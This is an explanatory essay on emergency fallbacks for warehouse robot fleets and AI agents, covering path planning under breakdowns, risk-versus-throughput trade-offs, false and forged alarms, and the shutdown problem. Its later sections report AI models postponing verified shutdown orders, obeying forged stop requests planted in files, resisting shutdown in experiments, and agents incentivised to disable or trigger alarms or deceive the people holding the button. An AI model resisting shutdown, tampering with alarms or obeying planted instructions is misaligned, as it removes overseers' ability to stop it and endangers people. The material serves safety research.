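SHARP and CGAR both assume that robots finish the movements they start. If the fifth of the twelve robots breaks down in the only doorway, no plan can get the remaining seven inside.

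With two doorways, most of the fleet can still reach safety if one is blocked. Suppose the third robot in one queue stops in the doorway 20 seconds after the alarm. The three robots behind it take 15 seconds to drive to the other doorway, arriving as the last robot in that queue passes through. They follow it at 40, 45 and 50 seconds, so eleven of the twelve robots are inside before the deadline.

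The three robots need to find out about the breakdown and have somewhere else to go. In *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Okumura and Tixeuil (2022) prepare backup routes in advance, and a robot switches to one when it detects a broken-down robot next to it. This works without a network, but robots further away may not know what has happened, so each backup route must avoid robots still following the original plan.

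Okumura and Tixeuil proved that every robot needs a route that avoids all the other robots' destinations, because it might break down on one of them. If the holding area has parking bays one behind another, a robot heading for the back could break down in another robot's bay. Bays along the side of a lane avoid this problem, although a breakdown in the lane could still block the bays beyond it. Finding a complete set of backup routes is hard in general, and so is checking one. Okumura and Tixeuil's program failed more often as they added robots or allowed for more breakdowns, so a warehouse may have to limit its plans to one or two breakdowns.

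Even a brief stall can cause a permanent deadlock. In *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding*, Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one robot has to cross a place before a second robot parks there. If the first robot stalls for one turn and the second carries on as planned, the second parks in the first one's way. They propose that each robot check the neighbouring places before it moves and give way to a delayed robot. Under this rule, $k$ one-turn stalls delay the fleet by at most $k$ turns. If a turn lasts 5 seconds, the plan with two doorways could have five such stalls and still finish by 60 seconds.

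Losing the network is most serious before the planner has sent out the routes. Robots that already have routes can keep following them, but the others need a stored destination and a way to take turns at the doorway. Fioravantes and colleagues propose that robots leave a mark on each place they cross, so that the next robot can tell when it may go. A counter at the doorway could serve the same purpose, but it would need a time limit, because a robot that never arrived would hold up every robot due after it.

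None of these planners accounts for people getting in the way, and the delays people cause add up in a queue. Suppose each robot has a one in ten chance of having to wait 10 seconds for somebody in the doorway. A robot on its own is delayed by an average of one second. The last robot in a queue of twelve is also held up by the delays of the eleven ahead of it, so its average delay is 12 seconds.

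Robots queuing for the doorway may block the people they are supposed to make way for. Robots outside the escape aisle should therefore wait where they are until the doorway is nearly free for them. Robots in Yu and LaValle's schedule similarly set off one step apart.

Robots can also create a queue by all choosing the same place. If every robot goes to its nearest doorway and all twelve are closer to the same one, the second doorway goes unused and the last robot again passes at 65 seconds. Robots with identical software are especially likely to do this, and could cluster like the robotaxis in North Beach. The fleet software should assign doorways and update the assignments as the robots move.

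If the network is down, each robot could choose between the two doorways at random. One doorway can pass eleven robots by the deadline, so this fails only if all twelve choose the same one, a 1 in 2,048 chance. With the 15-second margin, each doorway can pass only eight robots, and the chance that too many will choose the same one rises to about 15%. Random choice is therefore a reasonable backup, but assigning the doorways is much better when the network is working.

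Reserved places prevent this kind of crowding but can leave a robot with nowhere to go. If a robot's own Haven is no longer a safe position, perhaps because it is on fire, SHARP's rule still keeps the robot out of every other Haven.

### Moving some robots and stopping the rest

When the doorways cannot take the whole fleet in time, moving only the robots in the way is often better. Suppose five of the twelve are in the escape aisle when the alarm sounds, and the other seven are between shelves where nobody needs to pass. If only the five move, the last one goes through the single doorway at 30 seconds, well before people need the aisle. The other seven stop where they are, and can follow after the people have left if the fire is spreading towards them.

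A time-expanded network can help choose which robots move. The planner adds robots in order of the harm they would do by staying, starting with the most harmful, and leaves out any robot that does not increase the maximum flow. It then has to repeat the check with the halted robots as obstacles. Ma and colleagues avoid this complication by removing from the map any robot that cannot reach its destination in time, but they acknowledge that a real robot in that position might obstruct the others.

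*Push, Stop, and Replan* (Kulich, Novák and Přeučil, 2020) provides a suitable test for halting, although it was designed for traffic conflicts in ordinary warehouse work. The planner stops a robot to let another pass only if the stopped robot is off the other's path and no robots are waiting ahead of the one that continues, because waiting robots could cause a deadlock.

In simulations, stopping only the affected robots preserved much more of a fleet's output than stopping them all when the hazard was small. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, closed off a "dead zone" on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, as a warehouse might after a spill or a breakdown. A fleet of 15 robots completed about 50 jobs per run when every robot stopped, and about 210 when only those whose routes crossed the zone stopped. This comparison overstates the benefit of a partial stop, because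 the fully stopped fleet never restarted. The affected robots also drove into the zone and stayed there, which may be acceptable for a spill but would bring more batteries into a fire.

Ogorelysheva and colleagues also tried sending the affected robots round the zone. They proved that this causes no collisions if the robots always keep at least

$$d = 2P + 1$$

cells apart, where $P$ is the number of cells in the ring around the zone. A zone of one cell has a ring of 8, so the robots have to stay 17 cells apart even before anything goes wrong. Only five or six could work at once, and they completed about 74 jobs. For a zone of three cells by three, the spacing rises to 33 cells and the total falls to 38 jobs. Reducing the spacing to half the length of the ring raised the number of jobs to between 125 and 160, but with 25 robots, 3% of the runs then included a collision.

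A staged plan suits a warehouse where most robots can stand harmlessly between the shelves. It is much less suitable for a storage grid like the one at Andover, because a robot left on top is a hazard wherever it stands.

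## Weighing the emergency objective against normal operation

Every limit the warehouse has adopted so far reduces the number of deliveries. The 60-metre rule keeps robots out of the far end of an aisle every working day, even if the alarm never sounds. Designers have to decide how much normal work to give up before the alarm sounds, and whether any normal work still counts after it does. A rule that suits one decision can be absurd for the other.

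### Before the alarm

As an invented example, suppose the designers can choose among four limits on how far the robots may go from the holding area. The fallback fails if any robot misses the deadline after the alarm sounds.

| Limit | Deliveries per hour | Chance of failure if the alarm sounds | Weight $\lambda$ at which a weighted sum picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots stay parked | 0 | 0% | Above 12,000 |
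| 30 metres | 60 | 0.5% | 2,667 to 12,000 |
| 60 metres | 100 | 2% | 71 to 2,667 |
| No limit | 120 | 30% | Below 71 |

Under strict priority, the designers minimize the chance of failure and consider deliveries only to break a tie. The robots therefore stay parked forever, because every trip out of the holding area adds a little risk. Changing the figures would not help, since no trip is allowed under this rule, however valuable it is.

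With a constraint, designers set the highest acceptable chance of failure and then allow as much work as possible within it. If the maximum is 5%, they pick the 60-metre limit. The definition of a recoverable state is a constraint of this kind, and PRISM's adjustable threshold sets one for a humanoid.

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for risk from the value of the work:

$$\text{score} = U - \lambda P_f,$$

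where $U$ is deliveries per hour and $P_f$ is the chance of failure. If the alarm sounds once in 1,000 working hours, $\lambda$ is a thousandth of what a failure costs, measured in deliveries. The 60-metre limit is then the best choice if a failure is as bad as losing anything from about 71,000 to 2.7 million deliveries. The designers don't need a precise figure, but they do have to compare a blocked escape route with lost sales.

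A weighted sum has the drawback of relaxing the limit when work becomes more valuable. With a weight of 100, the robots stay within 60 metres. If each delivery is worth twice as much in December, the busiest month of the year, the same weight has the effect of 50 and the limit disappears. A constraint does not change when work becomes more valuable, but it gives no credit for doing better than required. It would therefore favour a limit with 100 deliveries and a 2% chance of failure over one with 99 deliveries and a 0.6% chance.

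Designers can use a constraint to exclude options and a weighted sum to choose among the rest. Zhong and colleagues propose a controller that does this. A learned model scores possible actions for progress and risk, but the controller rejects any action that fails a fixed safety check, whatever its score. In 600 simulated trials, adding the learned scores raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the fixed check alone.

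Staying recoverable may also cost less than it seems. SHARP's reserved routes home, for instance, did not reduce throughput on the standard warehouse map.

### After the alarm

Giving the emergency objective strict priority makes much more sense once the alarm sounds. If blocking the aisle is as bad as losing thousands of deliveries, no single delivery could justify a detour, so strict priority and a weighted sum nearly always lead to the same decision. Strict priority is also easier to test, and it won't keep the robots parked forever, because emergencies end.

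Putting the emergency objective above normal work can go wrong if the designers misjudge what counts as normal work. Suppose a robot has raised a 20 kg bin two metres, and somebody is standing underneath when a fire alarm sounds. A program that puts reaching the holding area above everything else would drive off with the bin still raised, and might drop it. Holding the bin steady was part of the robot's normal work, but a falling bin is just as dangerous during a fire.

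The robot has to compare harms. If "never injure anybody" were at the top of its list, it would freeze, because every movement, including lowering the bin, has some chance of injuring someone. If lowering the bin takes 20 seconds, the signal 5 and the drive 40, the robot arrives after 65 seconds and misses the deadline by 5. In the earlier comparison of moving and halting, an accident counted as 10 and staying put as 0.02 per minute. On that scale, the delay counts as less than 0.002 and a 2% chance of dropping the bin as 0.2. The robot should therefore lower the bin first, even if blocking the aisle did fifty times as much harm.

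*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on AI systems that accept correction, describes a similar problem on a building site. An AI system that stopped controlling its heavy machinery as soon as it received a shutdown signal could endanger people nearby. If it first had to take down everything it had started building, parts of the system would need to keep running for hours or days. The earlier rule for a raised bin lies between these extremes, since the machine does only enough of its task to remove the danger.

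A few deliveries are themselves needed to protect people. A hospital robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should probably finish its trip if the fire is in another wing. Designers should list such tasks in advance, because a robot that judges which tasks are important enough may keep deciding to finish when it shouldn't.

AI agents that work on software already do this occasionally. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions and tested how seven AI models responded. The models could ask a controller to check the request's signature. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the task collection. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, verified a shutdown order and then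 postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but gave the response for postponing. Others are worse, such as when an order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly used up and Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to work faster.

### How likely an emergency has to be

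An alarm may be false, so the designers also need a rule for when to respond. Suppose an evacuation costs 1, which covers the lost work and the small risk of moving, and a missed emergency costs 200. If the chance that the alarm is real is $p$, ignoring it costs $200p$ on average. Responding is better if

$$200p > 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > 0.5\%.$$

If 99 of 100 alarms are false, responding to all of them carries a total penalty of 100, while ignoring them all carries a penalty of 200 because one is real. The robots should therefore respond to every alarm, even if the staff are right that the alarm is nearly always wrong.

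This assumes the response always works. If it prevents the loss only with probability $r$, the threshold rises to $1/(200r)$. A fallback that works half the time has a threshold of 1%, so when 99% of alarms are false, responding is on average no better or worse than ignoring the alarm.

If there is time, checking the alarm first can avoid most of the disruption to normal operation, but the outcome then depends on what happens if nobody finishes the check. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous AI agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the agent stops if they are unsure. In the Hokkaido tunnel fire, by contrast, uncertainty delayed the evacuation.

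Thirty minutes may be short enough for that kind of emergency. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A warehouse robot with a 60-second deadline cannot wait for an investigation. During the few seconds a person needs to check a camera, it could take steps that disrupt little work, such as refusing new jobs and lowering its load.

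### Disruption and distrust

Even if every alarm is worth answering, the detector may be too sensitive. Suppose the current setting produces 99 false alarms for each real emergency and never misses one. The cost per real emergency is 100. A less sensitive setting produces 49 false alarms but misses one real emergency in ten. Its cost is

$$49 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 200 = 69.9.$$

The less sensitive setting is better, and would remain so until it missed about a quarter of real emergencies. This result depends on treating one missed emergency as equal in harm to 200 evacuations. If a missed emergency could kill several people, that figure may be far too low, and the more sensitive setting would be right.

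The calculation also treats each false alarm as a separate event, although repeated ones change how people behave. A robot will respond to the hundredth false alarm as promptly as the first, but by then staff might leave pallets in the doorway of the holding area, or disconnect the alarm from the robots to meet a delivery target. If carelessness cuts the chance that the response works to 40%, the threshold rises to 1.25%, and an alarm that is right 1% of the time is no longer worth answering.

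The true penalty for a false alarm is therefore more than 1, because it makes the next response less reliable. Managers can reduce the damage by finding the cause of each false alarm and making a disconnected alarm hard to overlook. For example, the robots could stop accepting new jobs until somebody reconnects the alarm.

### Forged alarms

Forged alarms undermine the calculation that weighs emergencies against normal operation, because the forger controls how often the alarm is false. Someone who sends many fake alarms can stop the warehouse repeatedly or lead its staff to ignore a real one.

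Biyani and colleagues found that AI models tend to be bad either at obeying genuine orders to stop or at resisting forged ones. They planted the forged orders in files and query results that the models read while working. The table compares these with genuine orders on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Disobeyed genuine requests, with signature check | Disobeyed genuine requests, no check | Obeyed planted requests, no check |
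|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed requests from nearly anyone, and Qwen 3.8 27B ignored about half of its genuine orders. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests and rejecting planted ones. With a check available, six of the seven models obeyed genuine requests more often, and Fable 5 improved the most. The check should also help models reject forgeries, but the researchers did not repeat the planted requests with it available. It also helps only if the model runs it. Over a third of the failures on these tasks came from models that called the request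 suspicious, and few of those had verified it.

Signatures suit orders from a control room but not fire alarms, because anyone who sees flames must be able to raise the alarm. Designers can instead limit what such an alarm can make the machines do.

### Emergency powers and who ends them

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) takes this approach for robots controlled by a language model. Before each mission, an operator signs a list of what the robot may do, with which objects, where and until when. A separate program rejects any action that falls outside the list or that it cannot finish checking. If the network failed during a fire, these rejections could leave the robot unable to act. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

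A short list of emergency actions limits what someone can gain by faking an alarm. In the warehouse, a false alarm could send the robots to the holding area, but not to a lorry in the loading bay. Each action still needs conditions, since stopping can block an aisle and releasing a grip can drop a bin. These conditions are easy to leave out. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the policy was meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had included that condition. The program therefore allowed a return that it should have rejected. Once the researchers added the condition, it rejected the same action. Chepuri and Srivastava have not measured how well the emergency list works in a real emergency.

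Starting an emergency should be easier than ending one. On the earlier scale, a false start has a penalty of 1, while sending the robots back into a real fire could have a penalty of 200. Anybody in the warehouse should therefore be able to raise the alarm, but only a named person should be able to end the emergency. AuthGuard-R requires more approvals for riskier actions. One operator can approve a drive along a public corridor, while disabling a safety interlock may take several people. Restarting a fleet after a fire seems closer in risk to disabling an interlock.

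Old jobs should not restart automatically when the emergency ends. AuthGuard-R does not allow a revoked mission to be reused, so the operator has to sign a new one and can check that the aisles are still passable. If an emergency order has a time limit, as California's geofencing orders do, the robots should not restart automatically when it expires, because the fire may still be burning. The expiry should prompt the person in charge to decide whether to restart them.

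Somebody at the scene also needs the power to overrule the fallback, for example if the holding area is on fire. That power need not extend to the whole fleet. Axios describes a comparable product for software agents, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agents need, so it does not depend on their cooperation. In the warehouse, a fire warden might be able to redirect the robots in one zone, while only the site's control room could redirect them all.

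### When a learned agent should give up

Engineers can program a threshold such as 0.5% directly, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to acquire it from rewards. Suppose it earns 1 for success, $c$ for falling back and 0 for an error, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If its chance of success is $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

Falling back earns $c$, so the agent should fall back when its chance $p$ of completing the task is less than $c$. With $c = 0.4$, it should attempt a task it has a 50% chance of completing and fall back if the chance is 30%.

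The rule for alarms has the same form. If $S$, $F$ and $E$ are the values of success, fallback and error, rescaling them so that success is worth 1 and an error 0 gives

$$c = \frac{F - E}{S - E}.$$

For the warehouse, carrying on through a false alarm is worth 0, evacuating is worth −1 and missing a real emergency is worth −200. This makes $c = 199/200$, so the robots should carry on only if the probability that the alarm is false exceeds 99.5%.

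Training an agent to follow this rule is difficult. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated the problem with a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. A small neural network could reach a goal, which counted as success, or a safe square, which counted as fallback. The passage to the safe square was always clear. Hitting a wall or exceeding 50 steps counted as an error. The network could always reach the goal within that limit if it learned the way.

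The researchers first used standard reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn more than average. The results depended heavily on $c$.

| Reward for the safe square | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It almost never fell back, and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and mostly fell back |
| 0.3 or more | It always fell back |

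At the start, the network reached the goal in roughly a fifth of its attempts. With $c = 0.4$, falling back was therefore the right choice at its current skill level. But the more it fell back, the less it practised, and it never became skilled enough to make trying worthwhile. Its updates also became smaller. Arora and colleagues proved that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the size of each update shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of all other outcomes. A network that nearly always falls back therefore changes very little with each update. Rewarding it for varying its actions, a common remedy, did not help.

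Their method, GracefulRL, keeps the same three outcomes but changes what the training maximises. If $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error, standard training with these rewards maximises $p_S + c\,p_F$, where $p_F$ is the probability of falling back. GracefulRL maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E).$$

The logarithm of $p_S$ falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so always falling back gets a very low score. Suppose $c = 0.4$, and one agent falls back 99.9% of the time and otherwise succeeds, while another succeeds 30% of the time, falls back 20% and errs 50%. Standard training scores the first agent slightly higher (0.401 versus 0.380), whereas GracefulRL scores the second much higher (−1.0 versus −4.1).

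The changed objective also changes the rule slightly. Suppose an agent's chance of success at a task is fixed at $s$, and it chooses how often to try. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy is to try every time if $s \geq c$, and otherwise to try a fraction

$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-s}$$

of the time. Under the original rule, an agent with a 20% chance of success and $c = 0.4$ would never try. Under GracefulRL's objective, it would try 75% of the time. This is useful while the agent is still learning, but worrying in a finished machine whose errors injure people.

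In the maze, GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than two stronger alternatives, one of which adjusted $c$ during training to keep it below the network's success rate. However, with $c = 0.8$, the network still learned to always fall back when the researchers trained it on 16 or 32 attempts per update, though not with 64.

The method also worked on language models answering mathematics questions, where the fallback was to reply "I don't know". Arora and colleagues trained models with five levels of caution, selected by a sentence at the end of each question. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting of the larger model cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With standard training, the smaller model again collapsed and learned to answer "I don't know" to every training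 question.

These figures leave room for improvement. If the least cautious setting answered every question, its success rate was 20.9% and the most cautious setting's was 17.8%. On that assumption, about a third of the cautious model's answers were wrong. An agent that followed the original rule perfectly at $c = 0.8$ would have been wrong in fewer than a fifth of its answers.

Rewarding the fallback can even improve normal performance. In Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, a model could succeed by clearing the board or fall back by surviving without finishing. With no reward for survival, it won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a survival reward of $c = 0.5$, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model without a fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when it had no reward to lose by guessing. A robot that earns nothing for reaching safety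 without its load might take similar risks as a deadline approaches.

These experiments test whether an agent can detect that it is likely to fail. In the maze, no alarm interrupts the network on its way to a goal it could reach, no hazard spreads, and the way to the safe square never closes. The 50-step limit starts when the task begins, not when an emergency is triggered. A network could do very well in this maze and still be unable to abandon a successful task in an emergency such as a fire. Testing this would require alarms at random moments, with a separate deadline and a passage that sometimes closes.

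### Safe positions for software agents

A software agent can also stop at a bad point in its task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old one as it goes. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete. For such an agent, a safe position is a state in which the system it is working on can be left alone without further damage. Arora and colleagues mention restoring a database to an earlier state or handing the task to another model as possible fallbacks, but they tested neither, and their experiments did not include coding agents or long tasks.

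The warehouse's distance limit has an equivalent here. Suppose the system can undo 50 changes per second, the deadline is 60 seconds, and the designers keep a 10-second margin. The agent may then make at most 2,500 changes before it saves a new state to return to. A payment or an email cannot be undone, so the agent should take such steps only when stopping immediately afterwards would be acceptable.

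Restoring a database, like lowering a bin, takes work after the order to stop, which makes obedience harder to judge. Biyani and colleagues count an agent as disobedient if it issues further task commands, presumably including commands to undo a half-finished change. One solution is to have a separate program restore the saved state after the agent stops. The agent can then stop immediately, and nobody has to trust it to only undo unfinished changes.

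### Incentives to cause or prevent the alarm

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine can't influence the alarm. A capable agent that is rewarded for both normal work and emergency behaviour may be able to earn more by doing so. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 100 from a day's work, and there is a 10% chance of an alarm. If the alarm sounds, the agent receives a fixed reward for responding properly. It could also disable the alarm or set it off, either of which would reduce its reward by 1.

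| Payment for responding | Leave the alarm alone | Disable it | Set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 99 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 105 | 99 | 149 |

If the reward for meeting the emergency objective is too low, the agent does best by disabling the alarm, and if it is too high, by setting it off. Soares and colleagues proved both results for a general agent with a shutdown button. They warn that an agent with an incentive to be shut down, but no way to reach the button, might deliberately cause harm so that people would press it. They also note that simple machines can easily be made to obey a button. The problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider tampering with the button or deceiving the people who control it.

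The middle row suggests a remedy called utility indifference. Whenever the alarm sounds, the agent receives the reward it would have expected without one, so it gains nothing by interfering. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that if this reward is calculated only from what the agent could expect once it reaches the point where the alarm sounds, the agent may still take a different route to avoid that point.

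Soares and colleagues found two deeper problems. An indifferent agent will not give up anything to keep its emergency behaviour working. It will not accept even a tiny delay to make new machines it builds respond to the alarm, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose in an emergency. It also has a reason to sound the alarm whenever things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Without interfering with the alarm, it expects 5. If it builds a device that sounds the alarm on tails, the alarm stays silent only on heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent gets 10 either way. In the warehouse, such an agent would set off the fire alarm whenever it was about to miss its delivery target.

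Several later proposals do not rely on a perfect balance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) recommends designing the button so that tampering with it takes a lot of physical resources, which the agent would rather spend on its work. This is also needed because indifference does not remove reasons to interfere that come from the work itself. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes giving the agent two duties, one not to interfere with the button and one to obey it. They act as constraints, so no reward has to match any other, but the agent would still have a motive to look for loopholes in them.

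Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutdown the agent's main goal and its work a secondary one. Shutdown then has strict priority even before an alarm, so robots would normally shut down instead of working. Conitzer avoids this by putting the off switch where only a dangerously capable agent could reach it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that shutdown is also easier to define than most other goals. But an agent might do damage on its way to the switch, and Conitzer acknowledges that people might keep moving the switch further away to get more work done.

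Another approach trains agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this makes them worse at their work. In a small grid world, a normal agent presses a button that gives it three extra steps, which it uses to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button only some of the time, no matter how many coins it misses by not pressing it.

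Thorstad also doubts that the incentive to resist is as strong as the theory suggests. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), useful traits such as patience can strengthen this incentive. Thorstad replies that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger may come to prefer stopping. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot similarly has a reason to accept being switched off if it knows that its estimate of what is valuable may be wrong.

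How well this works depends on the probability the agent assigns to the emergency being real and the penalty it assigns to missing one. When an alarm is false 99 times in 100, the chance of a real emergency is only 1%. If the agent valued a missed emergency at −50 instead of −200, its threshold would be 2%, so it would ignore the alarm, and that would be the correct choice under its own values.

The experimental evidence that models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to keep answering. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance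 in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. The resistance looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority than a determination to survive, but the same confusion can still lead a robot to block an exit.

People have the same incentives as the agents. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on deliveries has a reason to disconnect the alarm, and a manager who can blame any bad day on an evacuation has a reason to order one. Lowering the delivery target to account for time lost to alarms is a form of utility indifference, and it has the same weakness, since a shift that is already behind gains from an evacuation. Keeping the alarm out of reach of both the robots and the people responsible for their output is simpler, because nobody has to calculate the right adjustment.
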